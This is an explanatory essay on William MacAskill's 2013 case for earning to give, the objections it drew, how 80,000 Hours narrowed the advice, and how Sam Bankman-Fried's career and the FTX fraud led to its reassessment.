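# William MacAskill's 2013 case for earning to give, and how it was reassessed after FTX

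## What the 2013 article argued

Earning to give means choosing a higher-paid job in order to donate a large part of the pay. The phrase comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. Its best-known advocate is the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. As graduate students, MacAskill and Toby Ord promised most of their future earnings to charity and set up Giving What We Can, which asks others to pledge at least a tenth of theirs. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity named after the number of hours in a working life.

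MacAskill argued for earning to give in *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity* (27 February 2013), which appeared in Quartz, an online business magazine. The headline continued, "go work on Wall Street". He also posted the text on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, later became the most famous person to have followed advice of this kind, and when FTX collapsed in November 2022, the advice received much of the blame. How much of that blame it deserves depends on what MacAskill claimed.

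### Earlier versions of the idea

John Wesley, the English cleric who founded Methodism, preached in 1760 that Christians should gain all they can, save all they can and give all they can. Conversable Economist's *John Wesley and the Origins of Earn to Give* (2022) lists the limits he set on gaining: no work that harms life or health, no trade that breaks the law or evades customs duties, and nothing that injures a neighbour or his property (which for Wesley ruled out selling spirits, except as medicine). In *The Use of Money*, he also ruled out pawnbroking. He thought its evil plainly outweighed its good, and added that even if it didn't, we may not "do evil that good may come."

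The philosopher Peter Unger came closer to the modern version in his 1996 book *Living High and Letting Die*. According to a rough summary in *The Labor of Teaching Philosophy* (In Socrates' Wake, 2007), Unger wanted younger philosophers to quit teaching, go to law school, become corporate lawyers and give the money to organisations that help desperately poor people. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the academic version of his case, MacAskill credits Unger in a footnote with suggesting a similar concept in passing, on somewhat different grounds. MacAskill asks which career someone who already wants to help has the strongest altruistic reasons to choose, and sets aside the question of duty.

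### The three considerations

MacAskill compared earning to give with working at a charity, which is only one form of direct work. Direct work means working on a problem oneself rather than funding others to do it.

MacAskill began by comparing pay in finance with pay at nonprofits. He put the starting salary of a banker or investor at $80,000 a year, rising past $500,000 "if you do well", and typical career earnings at more than $10 million. Nonprofit salaries, he wrote, start at about $40,000, rarely pass $100,000 even for executive directors, and total about $2.5 million over a career. A banker who gives away half of $10 million therefore donates $5 million, enough to employ two nonprofit workers for their whole careers, and still keeps twice what she would have earned as one of them, though MacAskill does not mention tax.

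MacAskill's next argument was replaceability, the claim that the good or harm you do in a job is only the difference between your effect and that of whoever would otherwise have held it. Suppose a woman has had a heart attack and a trained bystander is already giving her CPR. If you also know CPR, pushing the bystander aside and taking over would make no difference to her. MacAskill thought that taking a sought-after charity job is a little like that, because the runner-up would do it nearly as well. In the academic paper, he gave the example of a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would have saved nine, her own contribution is one life a week.

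The same test gives a very different result for the banker. Someone else would have taken her job, but that person would probably have given little away. MacAskill put the average American household's giving at under 5% of income, with the share falling as households get richer. He did not calculate the difference in the article, but it follows from his numbers. The banker gives $5 million out of $10 million, and her replacement, on the same pay, would have given at most $0.5 million, so her taking the job adds at least $4.5 million to what charities receive.

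Charities differ enormously in how much good they do per dollar, and he called this the most important consideration. He wrote that training a guide dog and its owner costs about $40,000, while curing someone of trachoma, an infection that destroys sight, costs less than $25. At those prices, the money for one guide dog would pay for 1,600 cures, which he rounded down to 1,000. A charity worker can change jobs only so many times and probably can't work only for the very best organisations, whereas a donor can give to any charity and switch at any time.

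These considerations multiply. In the paper, MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good from her own charity job would have happened without her. Two times ten, doubled because only half the good from her own job counts, means her donations would do 40 times as much good as her work. He regarded that estimate as conservative. But an error in any factor changes the total proportionally. If the better charity is only twice as cost-effective, the total falls from 40 to 8.

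### What the sum depends on

The assumption about pay is the easiest to challenge. If a finance career brings in $5 million, half of MacAskill's figure, giving away half yields $2.5 million. Subtracting the up to $0.25 million that a replacement would have donated, the job adds about $2.25 million. That is not enough to fund one nonprofit career, and the donor now lives on exactly what the nonprofit worker earns. Any advantage would have to come from picking a better charity. MacAskill was more careful about this in the academic paper, where he noted that salary rankings ignore how many people drop out of a profession, and that the gap in median earnings might well be smaller than the threefold gap in his example, since a few very high earners pull up the average.

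The donor also has to keep giving for decades, and most of the money arrives late in the career. A commenter on *Wall St, Charity, and Saving the World*, MacAskill's companion post the same day on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, complained of the "total non-credibility" of promises that people in their twenties make about the future. Even so, on earnings of $10 million, a donor could drop to giving 30% and still add $2.5 million, the cost of one nonprofit career. In the paper, MacAskill discussed the risk that a young idealist among rich colleagues would come to share their outlook and keep the money, along with the risks of burnout and of failing to get the job. He suggested announcing the plan so widely that abandoning it would be humiliating, or signing a deed that makes the giving legally binding.

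The argument also depends on the supply of good charity staff. MacAskill wrote that the charitable sector is "people-rich but money-poor", meaning that it is funding-constrained, or held back mainly by lack of money. If it is instead talent-constrained, or held back by a lack of suitable people, the extra $4.5 million may be spent on hiring someone mediocre, or someone who leaves other useful work to take the post. The article's only evidence on this is its remark that competition for nonprofit jobs is fierce, but charities can have plenty of applicants for ordinary posts and still be severely short of people for the hard ones.

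### The trachoma figure

The comparison with guide dogs has held up poorly, and there was already reason to doubt it when MacAskill used it. Four years earlier, the charity evaluator GiveWell had warned in *Surgeries performed vs. cases of blindness prevented* (2009) against treating each surgery as a case of blindness averted. Late-stage trachoma turns the eyelashes inward so that they scrape the eye. Surgeons operate on people at risk of going blind from this, and the surgery does not restore lost sight. The condition comes back in perhaps 40 to 60% of patients, and not all of those at risk would have gone blind anyway. GiveWell estimated a cost of $80 to $240 per case averted, assuming that each surgery cost $20 to $60, half the operations failed, and half the patients would otherwise have gone blind. If only 5% would have gone blind, the cost rose to well over $1,000.

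Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work underlies much of effective altruism, used the same comparison in a 2013 TED talk. An EA Forum post, *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017), criticized him for it. Singer replied in the comments that he had misspoken and should have said "preventing" instead of "curing". He traced the number to an essay by Ord, who had used a published cost of $7.14 per surgery and a 77% success rate. On those figures, treating both eyes costs about $18.50. However, the 77% seems to measure how often surgery corrected the eyelashes, not how often it prevented blindness. An infectious-disease doctor, who disclosed that she was married to Ord, defended a figure of about $100 per case prevented, which allows for several operations to spare one person. At that figure, one guide dog costs as much as preventing 400 cases of blindness,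 and Singer thought his point would be just as strong at 40.

He is probably right about the logic, since forty to one is still a very large difference between two ways of helping blind people. The practical promise suffered more, because the donor in MacAskill's article needs a charity she can pay to do this. In *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention*, a blog post by a long-standing effective altruist, jefftk (2023) explains that the movement has mostly dropped the comparison because nobody has produced a high-quality evaluation of a vision-surgery charity to recommend. He prefers examples such as malaria nets, at around $5,000 per life saved.

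### What the article left out

In the Quartz article, MacAskill does not require the high-paying job to be harmless, and he lists no exceptions like those Wesley attached to his first rule. He did anticipate the question, and in the companion post on Practical Ethics he promised to write later about whether finance does harm.

In the academic paper, which appeared online that June, MacAskill defended two claims. The "Weak Claim" was that a well-paid and morally innocuous career with large donations is typically better than charity work. The "Strong Claim" was that a morally controversial career is often better than an innocuous one if it pays enough more. His examples of controversial careers included petrochemicals, the arms industry and speculation in wheat. He argued that if Sophie, his imaginary graduate, turned down the petrochemical job, someone else would take it and emit at least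 as much carbon, so her working there would leave nobody worse off and her donations would leave some people better off. Where a trader's choices do change who gets hurt, he argued that the harm can still be acceptable as a foreseen but unintended side effect, provided the good is much greater. He compared this to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the proceeds to save 1,200 Jews. He ruled out working as a hit man or drug dealer as "reprehensible".

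The other gap is that MacAskill compared finance only with charity jobs, not with research, policy or politics. Even if all his figures were right, they would show at most that earning to give beats one rather conventional alternative. Some early readers took it that way. In *How Good Is Earning To Give, Relatively*, written that same week, jefftk (2013) treated earning to give as a lower bound that other careers had to beat. But the radio summary in WNYC's *Want to Give Back* (2013) presented donating as "the most effective route" without qualification. MacAskill was inconsistent. He wrote in Quartz that "it's in fact better to earn a lot of money" and donate it, but in the companion post he said that this "certainly isn't the only way" to make a big difference. By June, in Petrie-Flom Center's *Which Field of Law Should You Go Into* (2013), he was telling law students that his considerations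 were not decisive for every person.

As evidence that people could live this way, MacAskill cites a former student who had joined the trading firm Jane Street and was giving away half his income. He does not name the donor. It was not Bankman-Fried, who also worked at Jane Street but was still a student in February 2013.

### Objections from 2013 to 2015

Jonah Sinick, who had worked as an analyst at GiveWell, answered each of the three considerations in an essay that 80,000 Hours reprinted in *Why Earning to Give is often not the best option*. On the choice of charity, he pointed out that GiveWell had searched for about five years and that its top pick, the Against Malaria Foundation, saved an infant's life for roughly $2,300. That was excellent, but far less impressive than a $25 cure for blindness, so the donor's freedom to choose was worth less than MacAskill supposed. On pay, he thought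 the argument depended heavily on the condition "if you do well". Only about 1% of Americans earn $500,000 a year, and anyone who can is likely to be much more capable than the average nonprofit worker, and might well achieve more than the two or three people their donations could hire.

Sinick's reply on replaceability seems to me the most damaging, because it challenges the premise that charity has people to spare. He argued that easy, valuable work, such as straightforward vaccination, already tends to attract funding, and that the remaining work needs people with both rare skill and strong motivation. If such a person turns down a job, the replacement may be much worse, may have to leave equally useful work, or may not exist. MacAskill had argued that donors can switch causes more easily than workers can, but Sinick replied that people working on a project are better placed to find out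 that it is failing.

In its introduction to the reprint, 80,000 Hours said it had never claimed that earning to give was typically the best choice, only that there was strong reason to think it better than a typical nonprofit job. That describes the narrower argument fairly but doesn't fit the headline. It also doesn't answer Sinick's point about skill, because the people most able to earn $10 million are the least likely to end up in a typical nonprofit job. Sinick did grant that people with an unusual gift for making money might do the most good by donating it.

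Quartz published replies on the question of harm almost at once. Brooke Allen, who had worked on Wall Street for more than three decades, objected that making the money may do more harm than the donations undo. *Why having a lot of bankers is dangerous for any economy* cited a Bank for International Settlements working paper, which found that beyond a certain size, a growing financial sector holds back the rest of the economy, partly by competing with it for scarce resources such as skilled workers. The Quartz writer conceded that MacAskill had called only for more generous bankers, not for more of them.

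*If you want to do the most good*, a July 2015 post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, repeated Allen's sharpest line: to undo the harm they caused, everyone in mortgage securitisation, the bundling of home loans into tradeable securities, would have to give charity "more than they have ever made." The post added that a donor can easily count the lives her donations save, while the harm from her job is diffuse and shared with thousands of colleagues, so she will tend to overrate her net effect.

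MacAskill could answer that Allen was adding up the effects of a whole industry, while one more altruist in it changes only the margin. This works if she displaces exactly one other banker. But MacAskill's co-founder had already argued against this one-for-one swap in a thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference* (Todd, 2012), because the displaced candidate takes another job and displaces someone else in turn, and so on. There are also economic reasons to think that a new entrant somewhat increases the total number of bankers, and in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours regretted having drawn attention to replaceability. The correction hardly affects the estimate of donations, since replaceability removed only $0.5 million out of $5 million, but it matters much more for the estimate of harm, which replaceability was supposed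 to reduce to zero.

The Practical Ethics post also argued that the appeal to replaceability has no limit, since a drug dealer, too, can reason that someone else would sell the drugs and give less to charity. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed that replaceability can excuse jobs whose harm is indirect and depends on circumstances, but never jobs that consist of gross violations of people's rights. The author answered with the example of ten assassins who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own. I doubt that this example refutes Chappell, since each assassin intends the death, but it shows how hard it is to excuse a contribution by calling it small.

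Amia Srinivasan objected to this style of reasoning in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. MacAskill compares a doctor in a poor country with a financier who gives $50,000 a year for 40 years to buy malaria nets. The doctor might save the equivalent of 300 lives over a career, but another doctor would have saved most of them. At $3,400 a life, the financier's donations would save around 580. Srinivasan didn't dispute the arithmetic, but she argued that such sums take everyone else's behaviour as fixed, and so treat trade rules, debt and the financial system as the background to one person's choice. A question like whether to reorganise the economy can't easily enter the calculation, because nobody knows what value or probability to assign to it.

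An effective altruist can reply that money will pay for politics as readily as for bed nets. Srinivasan granted this herself, noting that Friedrich Engels worked at a Manchester mill to support Karl Marx, an example MacAskill had also used in his paper. The reply addresses where the money goes, but it answers less effectively her other point, about where the money comes from. She wrote that you shouldn't deal in subprime mortgages even if the good effects would outweigh the bad, because "it's your life" and it matters what you do with it. MacAskill's answer in the paper was that Engels showed more integrity by doing a job he hated for a cause he believed in than he would have by refusing it. But unlike Engels, who knew quite well what his mill was doing, a trader in a large bank often doesn't know what the bank is doing.

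## How 80,000 Hours narrowed the advice before FTX

By September 2015, 80,000 Hours was already trying to change its reputation, which it had largely created itself, as the charity that sends graduates to Wall Street. Srinivasan's review that month still introduced it as the group that had raised eyebrows "by advising graduates to become philanthropic bankers".

### How one idea took over

The press liked earning to give from the start. In *Join Wall Street. Save the World*, a 2013 Washington Post profile, Matthews described Jason Trigg, a young man who had gone into finance to give away as much money as possible. Matthews noted that neither MacAskill nor Ord thought this was the best choice for most people, but later coverage mostly left that out.

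*Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of its errors, says the problem became obvious in August 2014 at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, where many attendees, "supposedly the people who know us best", saw the charity mainly as the people who advocate earning to give. The charity thought this had put off others who would have been interested in the rest of its advice. It said it had always regarded earning to give as one strategy among many and that the press loved to focus on its most memorable idea, but admitted it could have done a lot more to correct the impression.

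In a July 2015 post on the 80,000 Hours blog, MacAskill wrote that the charity had at first led with earning to give "very heavily as a marketing strategy", and that its staff had believed at least a large proportion of people should do it long term. After a discussion on Facebook, he clarified that by marketing he meant that the staff often illustrated their advice by comparing earning to give with charity work, as he had in Quartz, and didn't push back when journalists wanted to focus on it. He denied any intention to mislead. He regretted not foreseeing how well the idea would stick, or that the charity would have to steer journalists away from it.

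### The staff poll

To correct the record, MacAskill polled the team about altruistic graduates of good universities who would consider any career. He asked what share of them should plan on earning to give "in the long term", given how things stood in 2015 and where a few more people would do the most good. He and Roman Duda answered 15%, Benjamin Todd 20% and Robert Wiblin 10%. MacAskill cautioned that this was a straw poll and not a definitive answer, which is fair because the views of four colleagues at one charity are hardly independent.

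The question leaves out people who would enjoy a high-earning career but few others, for whom MacAskill still thought earning to give could be a great option. He expected many people to be in that position, which he saw as a reason for more flexible graduates to choose less common work. The words "long term" also exclude first jobs. 80,000 Hours often recommended consulting to graduates who had no idea what they wanted to do, because it offers training, contacts and a good credential, and a consultant can donate in the meantime. A graduate could therefore follow this advice, give away a large part of their salary for several years, and not count towards the 15%.

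The staff wanted most of the others to go into politics, policy, research, entrepreneurship or direct work at very valuable organisations. MacAskill added that earning to give was unlikely ever to be best for a majority, "just for the boring mathematical reason" that there are many more paths of other kinds. That reason is weaker than it looks, because the number of paths doesn't determine how many people should take each one.

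### From a shortage of money to a shortage of people

His better reasons were about how much money had become available. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, planned to spend most of its multi-billion-dollar resources over the next 30 to 40 years. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker set up by GiveWell and Good Ventures, were putting millions into research on making artificial intelligence safe, an extremely niche subject a couple of years before. Some people who earned to give could already each fund several salaries. Effective altruist organisations generally reported that they were shorter of people than of money.

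MacAskill referred readers to a forum discussion from that May. Kuhn (2015), in *How important is marginal earning to give?*, had pointed out that the Gates Foundation employed 1,200 people to help give its money away. At the same ratio, Good Ventures would need about 100, but it had around ten. Kuhn also couldn't remember any effective altruist organisation missing a fundraising target. One commenter replied that organisations set their targets by what they expect to raise, and that he had tried hard to fund a new organisation without much success.

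80,000 Hours made the case most fully in November 2015, in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. It called a cause talent-constrained if adding a paid worker with a certain skill would produce much more progress than adding money equal to her salary. When the charity asked four biomedical professors how much money they would give up each year for one excellent colleague, the lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions. It also expected the imbalance to grow. Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion, which would mean spending well over $400 million a year, but so far it was granting only several tens of millions. 80,000 Hours also expected donations from people earning to give to rise about tenfold within a couple of years as their careers advanced, and saw no comparable growth in the supply of people to spend the money.

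In Quartz, MacAskill had called the charitable sector "people-rich but money-poor". He was describing charities in general, which have plenty of applicants. Less than three years later, his own charity, 80,000 Hours, described the reverse problem in the causes that effective altruists had come to favour, such as AI safety and building the movement itself, where the work needed rare skills and usually a commitment to the cause. It had changed its mind much less about simple aid that donors can expand almost without limit. It addressed its November article only to readers who thought they could do substantially more good than by giving cash to the world's poorest people. If cash transfers were the best option, it said, money was the main problem, although it thought that aid also badly needed founders and people who could run logistics. It named the campaign against factory farming as another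 cause that was shorter of money than of people.

The shortage of people also undermined the argument from replaceability. In a July 2015 post, 80,000 Hours came close to Sinick's view, accepting that sometimes nobody else will take the job at the salary offered, and that the top candidate is often much better than the next. The charity admitted that it had sometimes oversimplified replaceability in a misleading way, and worried that some readers had been too ready to turn down jobs at high-impact organisations, "ironically, including at 80,000 Hours". It apologised for this, and for being slow to correct the idea after learning that people were misusing it.

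The same apology covered the charity's advice on harmful jobs. 80,000 Hours' early article *The replaceability effect* had said that for some jobs, replaceability makes the harm of working in an unethical industry "much smaller than you might first guess". The charity now replied that half of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm, and that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it anyway. It still used replaceability as an argument for earning to give, because so few people donate 30% of their income, but called it relatively weak and listed four arguments it thought stronger: some people are unusually good at making money, donations can move to whichever cause is most pressing, donors can draw on good research about where to give, and well-paid jobs often build skills and contacts useful later.

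### Hurford's reply

The main dissent came in August. In *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give*, Wildeford (2015), then called Peter Hurford, proposed a share of about 50% for the movement as a whole, and perhaps as much as 80%. He tried to work out how many donors each direct worker could put to use. The Against Malaria Foundation had two full-time staff and could absorb about $5 million more in 2015, or $2.5 million each. People earning to give had donated an average of $9,500 a year in one survey, so each staff member would need 263 donors, and 99.6% of people should earn to give. At the other extreme, he used GiveDirectly, which makes cash transfers, with a low estimate of $40,000 in extra funding per staff member and an optimistic donation of $56,000 a year per donor. He mistakenly put the resulting share at 29%, but one donor for every 1.4 workers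 comes to 42%.

His calculation for organisations that spend mostly on salaries is more informative. If a direct worker costs $50,000 a year, and 15% of people earn to give while the other 85% rely entirely on their donations, each donor has to give about $283,000 a year (Wildeford's figure was over $330,000). If 50% earn to give, each has to give $50,000, which was still more than donors were giving.

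Someone from 80,000 Hours replied in the comments that Wildeford had picked the two charities best able to absorb money, so they needed many donors. The surveys also covered people at the start of their careers, some of them still students, and many effective altruists could eventually give $100,000 to $500,000 a year. Another commenter, who preferred 25 to 50%, noted that many members would work in politics, universities, journalism or large foundations, where they would neither donate large sums nor need the movement to pay them. If half of the 85% work for employers like these, the required donation falls substantially, to about $142,000, and Good Ventures could pay part of that.

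Much of the remaining gap between 15% and 50% comes from differences in which people were considered and what counted as earning to give. Wildeford acknowledged that the poll was about talented, highly motivated people who were willing to take any path, while he was also thinking of everyone else, most of whom can more easily donate part of a salary than change careers. He also counted anyone who earned at least $60,000 and gave at least a tenth of it as earning to give, whereas the second commenter suspected that the charity meant something closer to giving half of a six-figure salary.

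A recruiter for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, objected to the distinction between talent and funding constraints. The recruiter argued that an institute that can't find a world-class researcher for $50,000 a year could be described as short of either talent or money. With reliable funding, MIRI could attract more researchers by running university seminars, hiring specialist recruiters and setting up visiting posts. The objection also applies to the definition that 80,000 Hours published in November, which compares a worker with her salary, so an organisation looks more talent-constrained the less it pays. 80,000 Hours replied that higher pay wouldn't help much, because AI safety skills take many years to acquire and few people were interested. The recruiter conceded that MIRI was currently finding mathematicians harder to get than donations.

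### The overcorrection

A year later, the worry was that too few people would earn to give. In *Should you switch away from earning to give?*, MacAskill (2016) reported that only 10% of attendees at that year's conference planned to earn to give long term. He still thought 15% was about right. In an informal survey, organisations had said that, on average, they were only slightly more short of people than of money.

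MacAskill was more concerned about which people switched than about how many. He imagined Jane, who could either donate $100,000 a year or write eight research papers, and Joe, who could either donate $50,000 or write three papers of the same quality. Jane would donate more, but she would give up eight papers for her $100,000, while Joe would give up only six for each $100,000 he donated. Joe should therefore earn to give and Jane should do research. MacAskill disclosed that he ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, which relied heavily on donations from effective altruists, so he had an interest in some of them continuing to earn to give. But at least one reader's experience supported him. A software engineer in Germany commented that the Effective Altruism Foundation was short of money again, and that he would mostly earn to give for the foreseeable future despite feeling better suited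 to direct work.

Some readers missed these qualifications and came to believe that 80,000 Hours thought earning to give was a bad option for almost everyone, or that the movement had no use for more money. Others heard about "talent gaps", assumed that any capable person could get a job at an effective altruist organisation, and were repeatedly rejected. In 2018, 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* and explained that causes lack specific skills, not talent in general. *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a forum post from the same year, similarly argued that each cause has its own shortages, and that earning to give was still "a very good choice" for anyone who puts poverty first.

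The correction probably had the most effect on regular readers of the 80,000 Hours blog, who needed it least and saw it repeatedly, while people who read about effective altruism once a year still thought of bankers. The charity had learned this by November 2020, when it wanted to dispel the impression that it cared only about AI. It decided against a blunt post saying that most effective altruists should work on something else, because its similar post about earning to give had "created a much stronger meme than we intended".

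### How far the retreat went

80,000 Hours lowered the share of people it thought should earn to give from "a large proportion" to around 15% of the most flexible graduates. But MacAskill ended his July 2015 post on the charity's blog by saying that while effective altruists perhaps rated earning to give too highly, "far too few altruistic people" outside the movement seriously considered it. He made the latter point in the Washington Post two months later. In the passage that Philanthropy Daily quotes, he held up Trigg, who was now donating half his earnings as a programmer, and called earning to give a path that "most people should at least consider". This is consistent with the 15% figure, since people can consider a career without choosing it. It is still odd that MacAskill led with earning to give in a newspaper so soon after regretting that he had let newspapers do so.

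He did not give up his defence of finance either. *If you want to do the most good*, the Practical Ethics post that repeated Allen's attack on mortgage securitisation, welcomed MacAskill's change of mind but called it puzzling that none of his reasons mentioned harm. His reasons were nearly all about how much money was available, so the advice could change back if the money ran short. MacAskill wrote in 2016 that he wouldn't be that surprised if this happened within a few years. He also thought that relying heavily on one donor, or a handful, would leave the work of building the movement in "a very precarious position".

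With a smaller share of donors, however, each one has to give more. By Wildeford's figures, 15% is enough only if those donors are rich or a foundation makes up the difference. 80,000 Hours' list of who should still earn to give included people with a really good fit for "tech entrepreneurship or quant trading".

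## Sam Bankman-Fried as the example that failed

Bankman-Fried fit that description closely. He worked as a quantitative trader, then founded a technology company that investors valued at $40 billion by the end of 2021. So although 80,000 Hours had cut its recommended share of donors to around 15% in 2015, he was well within the group it still encouraged to earn to give.

### The lunch in 2012

In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), an interview with podcast host Spencer Greenberg, MacAskill described how he and Bankman-Fried met. He had said little in public for more than a year, while a law firm investigated the links between FTX and Effective Ventures, a charity he had helped start and whose board he sat on. He has an obvious interest in how the story sounds, though several details don't flatter him.

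In 2012 MacAskill was touring universities with a talk about careers that do a lot of good. Before he spoke in Boston, at either Harvard or MIT, someone put him in touch with Bankman-Fried, then a student. Bankman-Fried had been active on an online forum about utilitarianism (the view that the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing overall), including in discussions of career choice and earning to give. The two had lunch, Bankman-Fried came to the talk, and they discussed his career plans. Bankman-Fried was considering earning to give, and perhaps politics or journalism.

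MacAskill remembered most clearly that Bankman-Fried said he came from a consequentialist household, meaning that his parents, both law professors at Stanford, leaned towards judging acts by their results. MacAskill had never heard of anyone growing up that way. Bankman-Fried's main cause at the time was the suffering of animals in factory farms, and they next met about six months later at a vegan conference. By then Bankman-Fried had an internship at the trading firm Jane Street. This impressed MacAskill, who was used to people agreeing with the ideas and then doing nothing.

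Bankman-Fried did not come to effective altruism through the Quartz article of February 2013, because the lunch and the talk came before it. MacAskill may have recruited him personally, and accepts that he was probably Bankman-Fried's first in-person contact with the movement and his way into it.

At Jane Street, Bankman-Fried seemed to do what MacAskill had said in the article that such people would do. MacAskill didn't know how much Bankman-Fried gave, but thought half his income was plausible. Most of it went to animal welfare, and some to groups that promoted effective altruism. MacAskill believed these included 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the donations may have helped fund the charity that had recommended earning to give.

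### From Jane Street to FTX

Bankman-Fried later founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. By early 2018 it was losing money, and a group of colleagues left after he refused their demand that he step down. They called him reckless and uninterested in management, and complained that he wanted to double down when he could have settled for a lower return. MacAskill, who was mostly in touch with the people who had left, expected the firm to fail. It recovered, and in 2019 Bankman-Fried opened FTX, an exchange on which customers traded cryptocurrency.

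The two men had no contact in 2020. When Bankman-Fried's wealth became public early the next year, MacAskill got in touch, mainly to ask whether he still planned to give the money away. Bankman-Fried said he would give away essentially all of it, but probably not for some years. By the end of 2021, he had put Nick Beckstead, a long-standing colleague of MacAskill's, in charge of a foundation. He planned to donate about $100 million over the following year and billions after that. MacAskill became an unpaid, part-time adviser to the foundation's Future Fund, which focused on threats to humanity's survival.

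In 2021 MacAskill was still watching for the danger he had raised in his 2013 paper, that the donor would keep the money. He had good reason to, since most wealthy people he had met who talked about giving did not follow through. But that worry was about where the money would go, whereas the colleagues who left Alameda had complained about how Bankman-Fried ran a business. His success had largely eased their concerns. Some decided that they had misjudged him, others that he had matured, and one kept most of his life savings on FTX. Investments from big venture capital firms reassured everyone further.

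A few people remained uneasy. One effective altruist estimated in November 2021 that FTX had a 10% chance each year of losing its customers' money, and halved the estimate the following March. He was thinking of hackers and bad investments, not fraud.

### Why one donor mattered so much

80,000 Hours presented this career as a success. It published Bankman-Fried's path as a story about one of its readers, and in April 2022 it interviewed him on its podcast. In the episode's introduction, it recommended taking a 10% chance of having $15 billion to donate, which is worth $1.5 billion on average, over a guaranteed $1 billion. That year, MacAskill was making the more general point that a few very large earners dominate donations.

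An invented example shows why this is so persuasive. Suppose a movement has 101 donors. A hundred are professionals who each give $20,000 a year, or $2 million together. The other founded a successful company and gives $18 million a year, 90% of the total. A careers adviser would do better to find one more donor like her than several hundred more professionals. An ambitious graduate can reason the same way. A 1% chance of giving $18 million a year is worth $180,000 a year on average, nine times what a professional gives, even though 99 times out of 100 the graduate would give nothing.

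Suppose each donor has a 5% chance of dropping out in any year, through bad luck or misconduct, independently of the others. The movement loses 5% of its income on average, however the giving is divided among them. If all 101 gave equal amounts, it would almost never lose as much as a fifth of its income in one year. With the founder giving most of the money, it has a 5% chance of losing 90%.

That counts only the money. Few people will hear about it if one of the hundred professionals turns out to be a thief, but if the founder is one, the press will treat her as typical of the whole movement, and her creditors may ask for past gifts back. She is also the donor the movement's staff have most reason not to question, because she pays their salaries.

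MacAskill had seen part of this problem in 2016, when he warned against relying on one or a few donors. Bankman-Fried looked like a partial remedy because he gave the movement a second billionaire donor alongside Moskovitz. MacAskill also saw some of the risk to the movement's reputation. Bankman-Fried wanted to call everything the FTX Foundation, but MacAskill thought it was a mistake to tie a foundation to a company, especially a cryptocurrency company. He told Clearer Thinking that he pushed for a separate brand, which is how the Future Fund got its name, though its money still came from the same source.

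### The collapse

In late 2022 a leaked balance sheet from Alameda shook confidence in FTX, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. A bank can run short when this happens because it lends deposits out, whereas an exchange is supposed to hold them. Bankman-Fried had assured people that FTX did, but he had moved customers' money to Alameda. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and MacAskill estimated that more than a million people could not get their money out.

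Three of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty. A jury convicted him in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud, embezzlement and criminal conspiracy, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. He applied to President Trump for a pardon in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026).

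A federal appeals court upheld the conviction the same week. Bankman-Fried had argued that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually get their money back. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the judges' answer that he defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it. He has since asked the Supreme Court to review both the conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* describes the petition, in which he calls the forfeiture a "crushing fine". As of late October, the government's reply was due on 16 November 2026, and the court had not set a date for deciding whether to take the case.

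Most customers have now recovered the dollar value of what they lost. FTX (2026) announced a fifth payment to creditors of about $900 million for 31 July. That brought the total to 105% of customers' accepted claims, and to 120% for a class of small "convenience claims", according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts*. Some claims are still in dispute. The percentages make the outcome look better than it was, because the bankruptcy court values each customer's holdings at the prices of 11 November 2022. Someone whose coins were worth $100,000 that day receives about $105,000, even if those coins would now sell for $500,000.

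Bankman-Fried still maintains his innocence, and in October 2026 he called the collapse "a run on the bank." Even a full repayment would not make his conduct a good bet, because the customers had not agreed to any bet and went without their savings while lawyers looked for the money. The podcast's gamble between $1 billion and $15 billion left customers out, because it involved a donor risking only his own fortune.

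### The first responses

On the day of the bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that if FTX's leaders had deceived people and misused their deposits, they had entirely abandoned the principles of effective altruism. In his personal statement, he wrote that the goal "in no way justifies fraud". He also acknowledged that some of the goodwill Bankman-Fried enjoyed came from ideas MacAskill had spent his career promoting, and wrote: "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed."

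Within days, 80,000 Hours put out a statement admitting that it had held Bankman-Fried up as a positive example of someone ambitiously pursuing a high-impact career. It withdrew the endorsement and began removing the passages that praised him. In 2023, it revised its advice more carefully.

The removals were reasonable, because nobody should recommend a fraudster's career to graduates. But they also took away the most prominent evidence that the advice could produce enormous donations. A charity that had presented Bankman-Fried as a success also needed to include him in any account of its failures.

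### What the advice was responsible for

Critics including the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, the philosopher Leif Wenar and the political scientist Yascha Mounk have argued that the movement's ideas, or its endorsement of Bankman-Fried, helped make the fraud possible. Three separate claims are easy to confuse here: that the advice to earn to give caused his career, that it caused his crime, and that it made people trust him.

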